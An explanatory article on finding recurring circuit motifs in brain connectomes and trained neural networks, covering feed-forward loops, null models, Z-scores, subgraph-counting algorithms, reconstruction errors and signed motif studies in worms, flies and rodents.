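# Finding recurring circuit motifs in brain wiring diagrams and in trained neural networks

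## What wiring diagrams, circuits and motifs are

A connectome is a map of the neurons in part of a nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, through which they signal to one another. Since the early 2000s, researchers have searched these maps for motifs, which are small patterns of connection, usually among three or four neurons, that appear more often than expected in random wiring. Trained artificial neural networks also consist of units and connections, and researchers studying how they compute have borrowed the term "motif" and sometimes the statistics used to find motifs. It is unclear how well the idea carries over, because biological wiring is sparse and has a physical location in the nervous system, whereas a trained network's connections are dense arrays of numbers set by training.

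### Graphs and the feed-forward loop

Network analysts treat a connectome as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The nodes usually stand for neurons and the edges for synaptic connections. *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis* (Kaiser, 2011) explains that a node can also be a whole brain area and an edge a fibre tract. A computer can store the graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each node. A 1 in row A and column B means that A connects to B, and a 0 means that there is no connection or that nobody has tested for one.

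The pattern that recurs most in this literature is the feed-forward loop. Picture three neurons. A connects to B, B connects to C, and A also connects directly to C, so that a signal from A reaches C by a short route and by a longer one. The adjacency matrix looks like this:

| from / to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A node's degree is the number of its connections. Its out-degree (the sum of its row) counts the connections that leave it, and its in-degree (the sum of its column) counts those that arrive. A has out-degree 2 and in-degree 0, B has out-degree 1 and in-degree 1, and C has out-degree 0 and in-degree 2. If the direct connection from A to C were reversed, the pattern would be a three-node cycle, in which every node has out-degree 1 and in-degree 1 and a signal can return to where it began.

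A subgraph is a small set of nodes taken from a larger graph, together with all the connections among them. Suppose neuron E, elsewhere in the same brain, connects to D and F, and D connects to F. Renaming E as A, D as B and F as C turns this subgraph into the one in the table. Graph theorists call these two subgraphs isomorphic, and a motif search counts them as two occurrences of the same type.

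Some patterns also have symmetries, meaning that their nodes can be rearranged without changing the pattern. Grochow and Kellis (2007), in *Network Motif Discovery Using Subgraph Enumeration and Symmetry-Breaking*, use these symmetries to avoid finding the same subgraph twice. Symmetries also affect how often each pattern appears by chance. A three-node cycle looks the same after each of three rotations, while the three nodes of a feed-forward loop all have different positions. There are six ways to assign three names to three positions, which gives six distinct feed-forward loops on three named nodes but only 6/3 = 2 distinct cycles. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, conclude that if three nodes are all connected to each other and a coin toss decides the direction of each connection, feed-forward loops appear three times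 as often as cycles. Finding many feed-forward loops and few cycles in a brain is therefore not evidence, on its own, that evolution favoured the feed-forward loop.

### From friendships to neurons

Sociologists faced this problem first. In the 1970s Holland and Leinhardt introduced the triad census, a count of every three-node pattern in a directed graph, in *The Statistical Analysis of Local Structure in Social Networks*. They applied it to 408 sociograms, charts of social ties within a group, such as who names whom as a friend. Sociologists call the feed-forward loop a transitive triad, as when Ann names Bill, Bill names Carol, and Ann names Carol too. Holland and Leinhardt also worked out the probabilities needed to calculate the mean and variance of these counts across random graphs with the same numbers of mutual, one-way and absent ties. A sociologist could then check whether a group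 had more transitive triads than its pairwise ties alone would produce.

Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs: Simple Building Blocks of Complex Networks*, acknowledged this earlier work and extended the approach to almost any kind of graph. They counted all 13 connected three-node types and all 199 four-node types in gene-regulation networks, food webs, electronic circuits and the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In a network of web pages, they counted only the three-node types. For most networks they also generated 1,000 random versions in which every node kept its in-degree and out-degree. They called a type a motif if the probability of finding at least as many copies in a random version as in the real network was below 0.01. A method for generating such random graphs is called a null model, and a different null model can produce a different list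 of motifs.

To express the size of an excess, Milo and colleagues used the Z-score:

Z = (count in the real graph − mean count in the random graphs) / standard deviation of the random counts

The worm's wiring had 125 feed-forward loops, against 90 ± 10 in the random versions, for a Z-score of 3.7 (the rounded counts would give 3.5). One electronic chip had 424 loops against 2 ± 2, for a Z-score of 285. In the food webs, the loop was rarer than in the random graphs. Random wiring with the same degrees would produce about 90 of the worm's 125 loops, and the Z-score doesn't identify which loops make up the excess of about 35.

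The phrase "building blocks" in the title suggests that motifs are more than patterns that occur unusually often. Milo and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward loop might switch on its output only when an input persists, and switch it off quickly when the input stops. Many of the input nodes in the worm's loops are sensory neurons, where this could filter out passing fluctuations. The motif counts did not test this possibility. Milo and colleagues also warned that their method would miss any pattern that is functionally important but not statistically over-represented.

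### Artificial networks and their circuits

The simplest artificial network relevant here is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function f to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, so a layer turns an input x into f(Wx). A network with three weight matrices computes W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x)), leaving aside some constant terms. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. Each matrix resembles a brain's adjacency matrix, except that its entries are positive and negative numbers of widely varying size, and almost none are exactly zero.

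Most language models use a different design, the transformer, which includes MLPs. A transformer first converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector, which they call the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers process each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. An early component's output therefore stays available to all later ones, unless something removes it. Elhage and colleagues measure the link between any two layers, however far apart, by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. They call the products virtual weights.

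Individual neurons are often poor units for analysing such networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, proposed using features instead. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons (sometimes just one neuron), that tends to stand for one thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. The paper defines a circuit as a subgraph made up of features and the weights between them. Later researchers usually reserve the word for a subgraph that is causally responsible for some behaviour. They often test for this by ablation, which means switching off a part, for example by setting its output to zero, and checking what the network can no longer do.

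Features are necessary because of superposition, in which a network stores a feature across many neurons that mostly serve other purposes. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found no equally clean car neuron, because the car signal had spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Superposition makes a wiring diagram hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

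The same essay borrowed the motif idea from systems biology, the field of the gene-network studies. Olah and colleagues use "circuit motif" to mean an abstract pattern that keeps reappearing in circuits. In "unioning over cases", for example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to either. They thought studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying single circuits. They found their motifs by inspection, without a count or a null model, and defined them partly by what the features represent. Milo and colleagues defined a motif only by its pattern of connections and how often that pattern occurs.

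### Three claims in one word

Calling a pattern a motif can mean that it occurs many times, that it occurs more often than expected from a stated random comparison, or that it does the same job wherever it occurs. These claims need different evidence, but using the same word for all three makes them easy to confuse.

Gene regulation in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows the difference between recurrence and excess. Milo and colleagues and Konagurthu and Lesk both counted 40 feed-forward loops in versions of the same network, so they agree that the loop recurs and disagree only about how many loops random graphs contain. Milo and colleagues found an average of 7 ± 3 in their random graphs, which gives a Z-score of 10. Konagurthu and Lesk, who also preserved the degrees, found 24.1 ± 12.3, which gives a Z-score of only 1.3, and they got similar results with a second method of randomising.

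A motif's over-abundance does not establish that its instances share a function either. *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs* (Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola, 2005) compared yeast with other species and found that the over-abundance of yeast's motifs had no immediate functional or evolutionary counterpart. *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) used about 30 differential equations to simulate the bi-fan, a four-node motif in which two input genes each regulate the same two output genes. Two of the simulated variants had the same wiring, and in both of them every connection promoted its target. One variant behaved as an AND gate, with output only when both inputs were on, and the other as an OR gate, for which one input was enough. They differed only in whether a gene needed both of its regulators to bind.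 The simulations cannot show how often real bi-fans differ in this way, but one plausible counterexample is enough to show that a motif's function cannot be inferred from its wiring alone.

Wiring still narrows the range of jobs a pattern could do, and the details of the connections determine which of them it does. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, modelled each node in a three-node pattern as a switch that is either on or off and updates by fixed rules. They tried every possible set of rules. All 128 sets for the feed-forward loop led to a single steady state, whatever the starting point. The three-node cycle has 64 sets, and depending on the rules it could reach a steady state or repeat itself every two, three or six steps. So a cycle can act as a clock, but a feed-forward loop on its own cannot.

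### Sparse anatomy and dense weights

All three claims, beginning with recurrence, are harder to test in a trained network because researchers must first decide what counts as a connection. In a brain, anatomy largely determines this. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, analysed a fruit fly brain with 127,978 neurons and 2,613,129 connections, leaving out connections of fewer than five synapses. The chance that one neuron connects to another is 0.000161, or about one in 6,200. Distance explains part of the pattern, as over 71% of the connections join neurons within 50 microns of each other, although fewer than 3% of all pairs are that close.

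In a standard MLP, every neuron has a weight to every neuron in the next layer. If any non-zero weight counts as a connection, the layer sizes fix how often each pattern occurs before training starts. Any two neurons in one layer form a bi-fan with any two in the next. Feed-forward loops cannot occur, because the direct connection from A to C would have to skip a layer. In a transformer, the virtual weights do skip layers, so almost any three components from successive layers form a feed-forward loop. Counts like these carry no information about what the network has learned. The units also have no fixed location. Reordering the neurons within an MLP layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes.

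Trained networks have one large advantage over connectomes. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers can see every weight in an artificial network, whereas a connectome shows which neurons connect but not whether, or how strongly, one excites or inhibits another. They looked at the largest weights first and did not know how much of the computation was in the long tail of small ones. A researcher who wants a sparse graph has to discard some weights or choose other nodes and edges, and either choice can create or destroy the patterns that a motif search would then count. It is not yet settled whether methods built for sparse, anatomical wiring can find reusable parts in dense, learned weights. Here, "reusable" means that the same part, or several copies of one pattern, does the same job in more than one task or place.

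## From brain tissue to counts of wiring patterns

Turning a piece of preserved brain into a graph takes several steps, and each step affects which connections the graph contains. A small pattern is counted only if the graph contains all of its connections, so early errors and choices also affect the motif counts.

### From tissue to graph

Most modern connectomes come from electron microscopy, because light microscopes cannot resolve most synapses or the thinnest nerve fibres. Technicians cut the tissue into thin sections, or mill away its surface a little at a time, and photograph each layer. Stacking the photographs gives a three-dimensional image. For the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal with a nearly complete connectome, researchers traced the neurons through the images by hand. This took more than a dozen years, according to *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome*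 (Matejek, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The resulting map, published in 1986, had 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance (a neurotransmitter) that acts on another.

Software now does most of this work. A segmentation program divides the image into small fragments and joins those that appear to belong to the same neuron. Another program detects synapses and identifies the neuron on each side. People then correct the result by separating neurons the software wrongly joined and joining pieces it left apart. Automation has made much larger maps possible. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (2026) puts the adult fruit fly's connectome at roughly 140,000 neurons and tens of millions of synapses. The MICrONS project's reconstruction of mouse visual cortex contains more than 200,000 cells, and its researchers also recorded the activity of about 75,000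 neurons in the same tissue.

To turn the image into a graph, researchers list every pair of neurons that share synapses and count the synapses in each direction. Matelsky, Reilly and colleagues (2021) note in *DotMotif* that this shrinks terabytes of images to megabytes or gigabytes but loses the neurons' shapes. Researchers then usually discard connections with few synapses and label the rest.

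The most useful label is whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. For the whole fly brain, Lin and colleagues used a classifier's predictions of which of six neurotransmitters each synapse releases. In flies, acetylcholine excites, GABA inhibits, and glutamate mostly inhibits. In the worm, the effect also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (*Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, 2026) therefore used signs predicted from the genes for transmitters and receptors that each neuron expresses. Of 3,638 connections among 297 neurons, they labelled 1,555 excitatory and 553 inhibitory. The signs of the other 1,530 (42%) remained unknown.

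### Reconstruction errors and the synapse threshold

Segmentation can go wrong in two ways. A split error turns one neuron into two or more nodes. In a feed-forward loop, A connects to B and C, and B connects to C. If the software splits B so that the input from A is on one piece and the output to C is on the other, the loop disappears. A merge error fuses two neurons into one node and can create a false loop. If A connects to B and C, and another neuron, D, connects to C, fusing B with D produces a false feed-forward loop.

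Reconstruction errors are more likely to break larger patterns. If each connection has a 90% chance of surviving reconstruction, and the errors are independent, a three-connection pattern survives with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and a six-connection pattern with probability 53%. Splits can also fill a graph with fragments of neurons if nobody has fully proofread it. The version of the H01 graph of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that one group of computer scientists used in 2025 had 142,660,662 nodes and 147,071,359 edges. That much cortex contains only tens of thousands of neurons, so nearly all the nodes must be fragments, and a motif count on this graph would mostly count patterns among them.

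The threshold on synapse number is meant to remove false connections, since a program that wrongly detects one synapse between two neurons is unlikely to do so many times, but it also removes real ones. In the hemibrain, a map of part of a fly's brain with 21,739 neurons, Matejek and colleagues kept only connections of more than three synapses, which left 841,720 of the graph's 3,550,404 edges, or 24%. If the edges had been discarded at random, only 0.24³, or about 1.4%, of the feed-forward loops would remain. The actual loss is probably smaller, because strong connections tend to occur together. In the whole fly brain, Lin and colleagues found that connections in three-node patterns have more synapses than average.

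A threshold can also change a pattern's type. If the direct connection from A to C in a feed-forward loop is weak, removing it leaves a simple chain.

The same synapse threshold is stricter in some datasets than in others. *Convergence-divergence circuits for multimodal integration of innate and learned opponent valences*, a 2026 study of a fly circuit, required five synapses per connection in the hemibrain but only two in FlyWire, the whole-brain map that Lin and colleagues analysed. The hemibrain's layers are about 8 nanometres apart and FlyWire's about 40, so a typical synapse spans 25–60 images in the hemibrain and 5–12 in FlyWire. The coarser images yield fewer detected synapses per connection. Lin and colleagues nevertheless used a threshold of five on FlyWire. When they varied it, the share of connections that run in both directions and the overall clustering changed little, though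 some three-node counts could still be less stable.

*A method for repeated neural circuit identification in noisy brain graph data* (2019) proposes avoiding a hard threshold by treating each connection's confidence score as the probability that it exists, then sampling many possible graphs and counting the pattern in each. For example, if a loop's three connections have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, it appears in about 40% of the samples. A threshold of 0.6 would remove the loop, while a threshold of 0.4 would count it as certain. The motif count then reflects the uncertainty in the connections, but the method depends on accurate scores and does not repair a neuron that the software has split.

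### Counting every subgraph of a given size

Once the graph exists, researchers can search it in two ways. A census counts every connected subgraph of a chosen size and sorts them by type, while a query searches for one pattern that the researchers have specified.

A well-known census algorithm is Sebastian Wernicke's ESU, short for "enumerate subgraphs". Take five neurons with the connections 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 3→4 and 5→4. There are ten ways to choose three of them, but most of these trios include a neuron with no connection to the other two. ESU finds the connected trios by growing outwards from each neuron in turn. It ignores the direction of connections at this stage and follows two rules that prevent it from finding the same trio twice:

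- It adds only neurons with a higher number than the starting neuron.
- When it adds a neuron, it extends its list of candidates only with neighbours of that neuron that are not already in the group or connected to an earlier member of it.

Starting from neuron 1, the candidates are 2 and 3. ESU takes 2 off the list and adds it to the group. Neuron 2 brings no new candidates, since 3 is already on the list, so adding 3 completes the trio {1, 2, 3}. ESU then goes back and adds 3 to neuron 1 without 2. Neuron 2 cannot return to the list, because it is a neighbour of 1, and the only new candidate is 4. This gives {1, 3, 4}. The whole search runs as follows:

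| Starting neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Type of subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Feed-forward loop |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Chain (1→3→4) |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Chain (2→3→4) |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Two neurons converging on one (3→4←5) |
| 4 | 5 | None available | None |
| 5 | None available | None | None |

To sort the subgraphs, a program must recognise the same pattern under different node names. One way is to write out the adjacency matrix as a string of zeros and ones for every ordering of the nodes and keep the smallest string as the standard form. For a feed-forward loop this is always 000100110, whichever three neurons form it. Three nodes have only six orderings, but the number rises quickly as nodes are added, and nobody knows a method that can find such a standard form in time that grows only polynomially with the number of nodes.

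Matejek and colleagues used a related algorithm, Kavosh, which also finds each subgraph only from its lowest-numbered neuron, so they could divide the starting neurons among many processors. They then added edge colours, which are labels for types of connection. In the two worm graphs that recorded connection type, the colours stood for chemical synapses, electrical junctions or both. In the fly graph, the colours separated moderate connections from strong ones, which had ten or more synapses.

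Colours multiply the number of types. With two colours, such as excitatory and inhibitory, the feed-forward loop has 2³ = 8 versions. The three-node cycle has only four, because some of its colourings are rotations of one another. Szilagyi and colleagues used three labels, including "unknown", which expanded the 13 connected three-node types to 710.

Researchers must also decide whether to count a pattern that sits inside a denser one. An induced count classifies each group of neurons by all the connections among them, so a feed-forward loop with an extra connection from C back to A counts as a different pattern. A partial, or non-induced, count would still include the loop. In *Discovering Motifs to Fingerprint Multi-Layer Networks*, Sharma, Renz and Hövel (2024) ignored the direction of the worm's connections and found 4,055 triangles and 56,984 two-connection "wedges" by the partial method.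 Each triangle contains three wedges, so the induced count of wedges is 56,984 − 3 × 4,055 = 44,819. Szilagyi and colleagues found 64,962 induced three-node subgraphs and 193,487 partial ones in their directed version of the worm's wiring. Raw totals from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same kind of count.

### Why larger patterns cost so much

The main difficulty is the number of subgraphs. A neuron with 1,000 neighbours belongs to at least 499,500 connected trios, about 166 million groups of four and about 41 billion groups of five. Matejek and colleagues' figures for the fly graph, without colours, show the result:

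| Neurons in subgraph | Subgraphs found | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 126,610,248 | 9.44 minutes |
| 4 | 36,041,949,778 | 2.15 days |
| 5 | 12,522,283,314,604 | 2.77 years |

They finished the five-neuron census in under seven days using about 150 processors. With edge colours, the census took 6.12 years of processor time. Matelsky and colleagues note that the number of possible types also grows, from 199 with four nodes to 9,364 with five and more than 1.5 million with six.

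These times cover only the real graph. Finding which types are unusually common requires repeating the census on random graphs. Counting the five-neuron patterns in 1,000 random graphs would take about 2,770 years of processor time if each graph took as long as the real one. Matejek and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the 26 trillion subgraphs they counted in eleven connectomes are evidence that patterns recur, but not that any pattern is more common than expected by chance.

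One remedy is a sampled version of ESU, which follows each branch of the search with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half at each of three levels, the search finds any given trio with probability 1/8, and multiplying the count by eight estimates the total. This works well for common patterns, but a pattern that occurs only ten times has roughly a one-in-four chance of being missed altogether if the ten occurrences are sampled independently. Rare patterns can matter because some, such as a large group of fully interconnected neurons, would almost never arise by chance.

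Another option is to divide the graph into communities of closely connected neurons and search within each. With five communities, Matejek and colleagues found 55% fewer four-neuron subgraphs in the fly than in the full census, but the proportions of the different types stayed similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical proportions). With 30 communities, the similarity fell to 0.79. The method misses every pattern that crosses a community boundary, which is a serious omission when studying how brain regions communicate.

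*Exploiting Large Neuroimaging Datasets to Create Connectome-Constrained Approaches* (Johnson, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a guided search. It starts with small undirected patterns, tests whether each is over-represented, and adds further structure and labels to the promising ones. In the fly's central complex, this reduced billions of candidates to a few dozen. The approach relies on interesting large patterns containing interesting smaller ones, so the first step could discard a five-neuron motif built entirely from ordinary three-neuron parts. Testing many candidates in succession on the same data also makes false positives more likely unless the statistics correct for it.

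### Searching for one named pattern

Searching for one type of wiring pattern takes much less computation than counting every type. Matelsky and colleagues built DotMotif, a tool that lets a researcher describe a pattern in a few lines of text, including conditions on cell type or number of synapses, and then searches the connectome for it. In one test on the hemibrain, they searched for connections within a certain range of strengths from the antennal lobe, which processes smell, to Kenyon cells, which are involved in memory. DotMotif found seven instances, and an equivalent query written directly for the hemibrain's database gave the same result.

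Larger graphs need faster searches. Conventional programs match the pattern's nodes one at a time, starting from nothing. Dindoost, Alvarado Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *HiPerMotif*, begin with a connection:

1. They renumber the pattern's nodes so that the best-connected ones come first.
2. They go through every connection in the brain graph and keep those that could match the pattern's first connection, checking labels, degrees and shared neighbours.
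3. They extend each surviving match one neuron at a time with a conventional search.

The version of FlyWire used to test HiPerMotif has 139,255 neurons and 2,700,513 connections. There are about 19 billion ordered pairs of neurons, so starting a search from actual connections rules out almost all of the possible first pairs. On five randomly generated patterns, HiPerMotif was up to 66 times as fast as the slowest program it was compared with. It also completed searches of the H01 graph in 21 to 1,210 seconds, while the other programs could not complete them.

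Queries work well for testing existing hypotheses, such as whether a circuit known from one brain region occurs in another, but they cannot reveal a pattern that nobody has thought to look for.

### A Z-score by hand

The worm data of Milo and colleagues show how researchers go from counting a pattern to claiming that it is unusually common. Their graph had 252 neurons and 509 connections. Szilagyi and colleagues had far more connections, 3,638, mainly because Milo and colleagues included a connection only if it had at least five synapses. One of the patterns Milo and colleagues counted was the bi-fan, in which two neurons both connect to the same two targets.

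They randomised the graph by swapping connections. If neuron P connects to Q and R connects to S, a swap makes P connect to S and R connect to Q, so every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. For four-node patterns, the random graphs also had to contain the same number of each of the 13 three-node types as the real one, a condition Milo and colleagues describe in their *Supplementary Web material*. They kept swapping, favouring swaps that brought the three-node counts closer to the real values, until all 13 matched. This ensured that an excess of bi-fans was not a by-product of an excess of some smaller pattern.

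The worm had 127 bi-fans, and the random graphs had 55 ± 13. The calculation is:

Z = (127 − 55) / 13 = 72 / 13 ≈ 5.5

Milo and colleagues printed 5.3, and rounding in the published mean and standard deviation accounts for the difference.

To qualify as a motif, a pattern had to pass two tests besides the 1% probability cutoff. It had to occur at least four times with no neurons in common, so that one unusual cluster could not produce the result. The real count also had to exceed the random average by more than 10%, because a small difference can have a high Z-score if the random counts hardly vary. The bi-fan's count was 131% above the random average. The bi-parallel, in which one neuron reaches a target through two intermediates, stood out even more, with 227 occurrences compared with 35 ± 10 in the random networks and a reported Z-score of 20.

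### Counts in the worm

Later worm connectomes let researchers test whether such patterns are stable between animals. Matejek and colleagues compared eight worms from hatching to adulthood and found that the proportions of three-node types were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.977. An adult male and an adult hermaphrodite had a similarity of 0.995, although they shared only 3,572 of their 7,725 and 6,897 connections, respectively.

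This similarity surprised Matejek and colleagues, but it may arise partly because sparse patterns are easier to form than dense ones. Matelsky and colleagues counted undirected patterns of up to six nodes in the worm and in an early MICrONS graph of 334 mouse neurons. The most frequent patterns tended to be the same in both, and also in random graphs matched to each. Directed patterns differed more between the two animals. The most common three-node pattern was two neurons converging on a third in the worm, and one neuron connecting to two others in the mouse.

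Adding signs (excitatory or inhibitory) to the worm's connections separates patterns that an unsigned count combines. Szilagyi and colleagues left the wiring unchanged, shuffled the neurotransmitters among the neurons 1,000 times, and recomputed the signs each time. Their Z-scores measure how unusual the arrangement of excitation and inhibition is for the existing wiring, whereas those of Milo and colleagues measure how unusual the wiring itself is.

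Three of the eight signed feed-forward loops were over-represented. In one, with a Z-score of 4.18, A excites both B and C while B inhibits C, so the direct and indirect routes from A to C have opposite effects. Another loop with opposing routes and the loop with three excitatory connections each had a Z-score of 3.09. The count of the all-excitatory loop fell significantly when Szilagyi and colleagues changed 10% of the signs at random to imitate prediction errors, and they advise against treating it as a core feature of the worm's wiring. Two kinds of three-neuron cycle had higher Z-scores than all three loops. The negative feedback loop, in which a neuron's activity eventually suppresses itself, scored 5.14, and a cycle with two inhibitory connections scored 4.54.

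These results are based on incomplete labels, because only 40% of the three-node subgraphs had a known sign on every connection. They also depend on what the shuffling preserves. When Szilagyi and colleagues shuffled the signs directly, the number of over-represented types in the partial count rose from 49 to 179.

### Counts in rat and mouse cortex

The best-known motif study of mammalian cortex used electrical recordings rather than electron microscopy. In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005) analysed recordings from slices of young rats' visual cortex. In 816 attempts, experimenters inserted electrodes into up to four neighbouring neurons of one type, made each fire in turn, and measured the response in the others. This method tests far fewer neurons than a reconstruction, but it detects working connections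 and measures their strength.

Song and colleagues found 931 of 8,050 possible connections, a rate of 11.6%. If connections formed independently, 0.116² of the 4,025 pairs tested, or about 54, would be connected in both directions. They found 218, four times as many. Neither the distance between the neurons nor their depth in the slice explained the excess. Depth could matter because it affects how many of a neuron's fibres are severed when the slice is cut.

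To test trios of neurons, Song and colleagues built random trios from pairs with the same frequencies of one-way and two-way connections as the real data. This prevented the excess of two-way pairs from creating an excess of trios. They also corrected for testing 16 patterns at once. Several densely connected patterns were still over-represented, and *The Few, the Strong* (2005), a summary published with the study, highlights two of them. Broadly, if A is connected to B and B to C, in whichever direction, a connection between A and C is several times more likely than expected by chance. The strongest connections were especially clustered. Those above 1.2 millivolts made up 17% of connections but about half of the total strength.

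According to *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, Perin and colleagues (2011) studied the same type of cell in rats aged 14 to 16 days. They found that the more neighbours two neurons share, the more likely they are to be connected. This suggests that the triangles are part of larger clusters, which a three-node count alone would not reveal.

Studies of other parts of the cortex have found a smaller excess of two-way pairs, or none. *Slicing, sampling, and distance-dependent effects affect network measures* cites a study by Lefort and colleagues that found no excess. Lin and colleagues analyzed 111 neurons from the upper layers of mouse visual cortex, reconstructed by electron microscopy in an early phase of MICrONS, and found 1.6 times as many two-way pairs as expected if connections were independent. The fourfold excess may be specific to the deep-layer neurons of young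 rats, or the two methods may detect different connections. The 111-neuron sample is also very small compared with the full MICrONS reconstruction.

### Counts in the whole fly brain

Lin and colleagues' analysis of the fly is much larger and covers an entire brain. They calculated reciprocity, the probability that a connection from one neuron to another is matched by one in the opposite direction, and compared it with the reciprocity of earlier connectomes. The last column below gives the ratio of each connectome's reciprocity to that of random graphs that preserve every neuron's degrees.

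| Nervous system | Neurons | Connections | Reciprocity | Ratio to random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 127,978 | 2,613,129 | 0.138 | 43.8 |
| Worm, hermaphrodite | 302 | 3,242 | 0.372 | 5.0 |
| Worm, male | 364 | 3,467 | 0.386 | 6.0 |
| Zebrafish larva, part of hindbrain | 419 | 5,605 | 0.113 | 2.6 |
| Mouse, part of visual cortex | 111 | 659 | 0.088 | 1.3 |

Two-way connections are more common than in random graphs in every case, but the ratios do not measure how strongly each species favours them. The fly's ratio is very large because its connections are so sparse that random graphs contain almost no two-way pairs. It falls to 7.2 when the random graphs also preserve the number of connections between brain regions. The zebrafish and mouse samples also cover only part of each brain, and the synapse thresholds differ.

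Among three-node patterns, the three types with only two one-way connections were rarer in the fly than in the random graphs, and the other ten were more common. The fly had 3,962,277 feed-forward loops and 280,558 three-node cycles, a ratio of 14 to 1. Choosing the direction of each connection at random in a fully connected trio would give a ratio of 3 to 1. The random graphs had even fewer cycles than the fly.

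Of all the neurons, 113,978 (89%) belong to at least one feed-forward loop, so membership is little guide to what a particular neuron does. The transmitter labels are more informative. The most common kind of feed-forward loop consists of three excitatory neurons, whereas each of the three most common kinds of cycle includes at least one inhibitory neuron. Lin and colleagues suggest that these cycles may provide indirect feedback inhibition, in which a neuron's activity leads other neurons in the cycle to inhibit it. A cycle of only excitatory neurons could instead amplify its own activity, but a count that ignored whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory would treat both kinds of cycle as the same motif.

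### Testing what a motif does

Testing such a suggestion requires experiments on living tissue. Szilagyi and colleagues found 172 trios of neurons in the worm that form the cycle with two inhibitory connections, which in theory can switch between two stable states. They propose activating or silencing one neuron in a trio and recording the other two. For the loop in which B inhibits C, they propose stimulating the sensory neurons and checking whether the interneurons respond to relative changes in the input.

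Physiologists have done this kind of test on a similar loop in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Incoming fibres there excite a pyramidal cell directly and also excite inhibitory neurons that connect to the same cell. In 2001 Frédéric Pouille and Massimo Scanziani found that two inputs could combine to make the cell fire only if they arrived less than about two milliseconds apart, because inhibition followed so soon after excitation. The cell's ability to detect nearly simultaneous inputs therefore depends on the short delay between excitation and inhibition, which a graph of neurons and signed connections does not record.

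## How the choice of random comparison changes which motifs are found

Two-way connections in the fly brain looked far less unusual once Lin and colleagues' random graphs also matched the real number of connections between brain regions. The patterns that count as motifs depend partly on how much of the real graph researchers choose to keep in their random graphs.

### A ladder of null models

The simplest null model, the Erdős–Rényi model, keeps the number of neurons and connections and places the connections at random. Other null models keep more:

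| Null model | What the random graphs keep | What can still make a pattern stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Number of neurons and connections | Hubs, two-way pairs, cell types, distance |
| Degrees (the configuration model) | Each neuron's in-degree and out-degree | Two-way pairs, cell types, distance |
| Degrees and reciprocity | Each neuron's number of two-way, incoming one-way and outgoing one-way connections | Cell types, distance |
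| Degrees and cell types | Degrees, plus the number of connections from each cell type to each other type | Two-way pairs, distance, the arrangement within each type |
| Distance | The chance of a connection at each distance | Hubs, two-way pairs, cell types |

Degrees matter because a few highly connected neurons create many small patterns by themselves. In a large, sparse random graph with fixed degrees, the expected number of feed-forward loops is approximately

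⟨k_out(k_out − 1)⟩ × ⟨k_in k_out⟩ × ⟨k_in(k_in − 1)⟩ / ⟨k⟩³

where angle brackets mean an average over all neurons and ⟨k⟩ is the average out-degree. The three factors correspond to A, which needs two outgoing connections, B, which needs one incoming and one outgoing, and C, which needs two incoming. If every neuron has ten incoming and ten outgoing connections, the formula gives 90 × 100 × 90 / 1,000 = 810 loops. If half the neurons have two of each and the other half have 18, the average is still ten, but the expected number rises to about 3,889. An Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density has about 1,000 loops, so the hubs alone would make the loop look like a motif.

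*Stability from Structure* (2009), a study of metabolic networks, got "almost completely opposite" results when it replaced an Erdős–Rényi comparison with a degree-preserving one. Over-represented patterns became under-represented, and vice versa. The degree-preserving graphs contained more two-way connections, which made some previously striking patterns common by chance.

Keeping node types in the random networks can also weaken a result. *Generating confidence intervals on biological networks* (2007) compared a network of interacting proteins with random versions that took account of what each protein is known to do. This halved the Z-score for groups of four fully interconnected proteins, although all four-node patterns remained over-represented.

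The wiring between cell types may be enough to explain some properties of a connectome. Kopel (2026), in *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis*, studied a random walk through a male fly's nervous system, in which a walker moves from each neuron to one of its targets with a probability proportional to the number of synapses between them. The walker's position can depend on its starting neuron for a long time. In an exploratory analysis, random graphs that preserved the wiring between cell types reproduced this slow mixing, so it does not seem to depend on exactly which neurons of each type connect.

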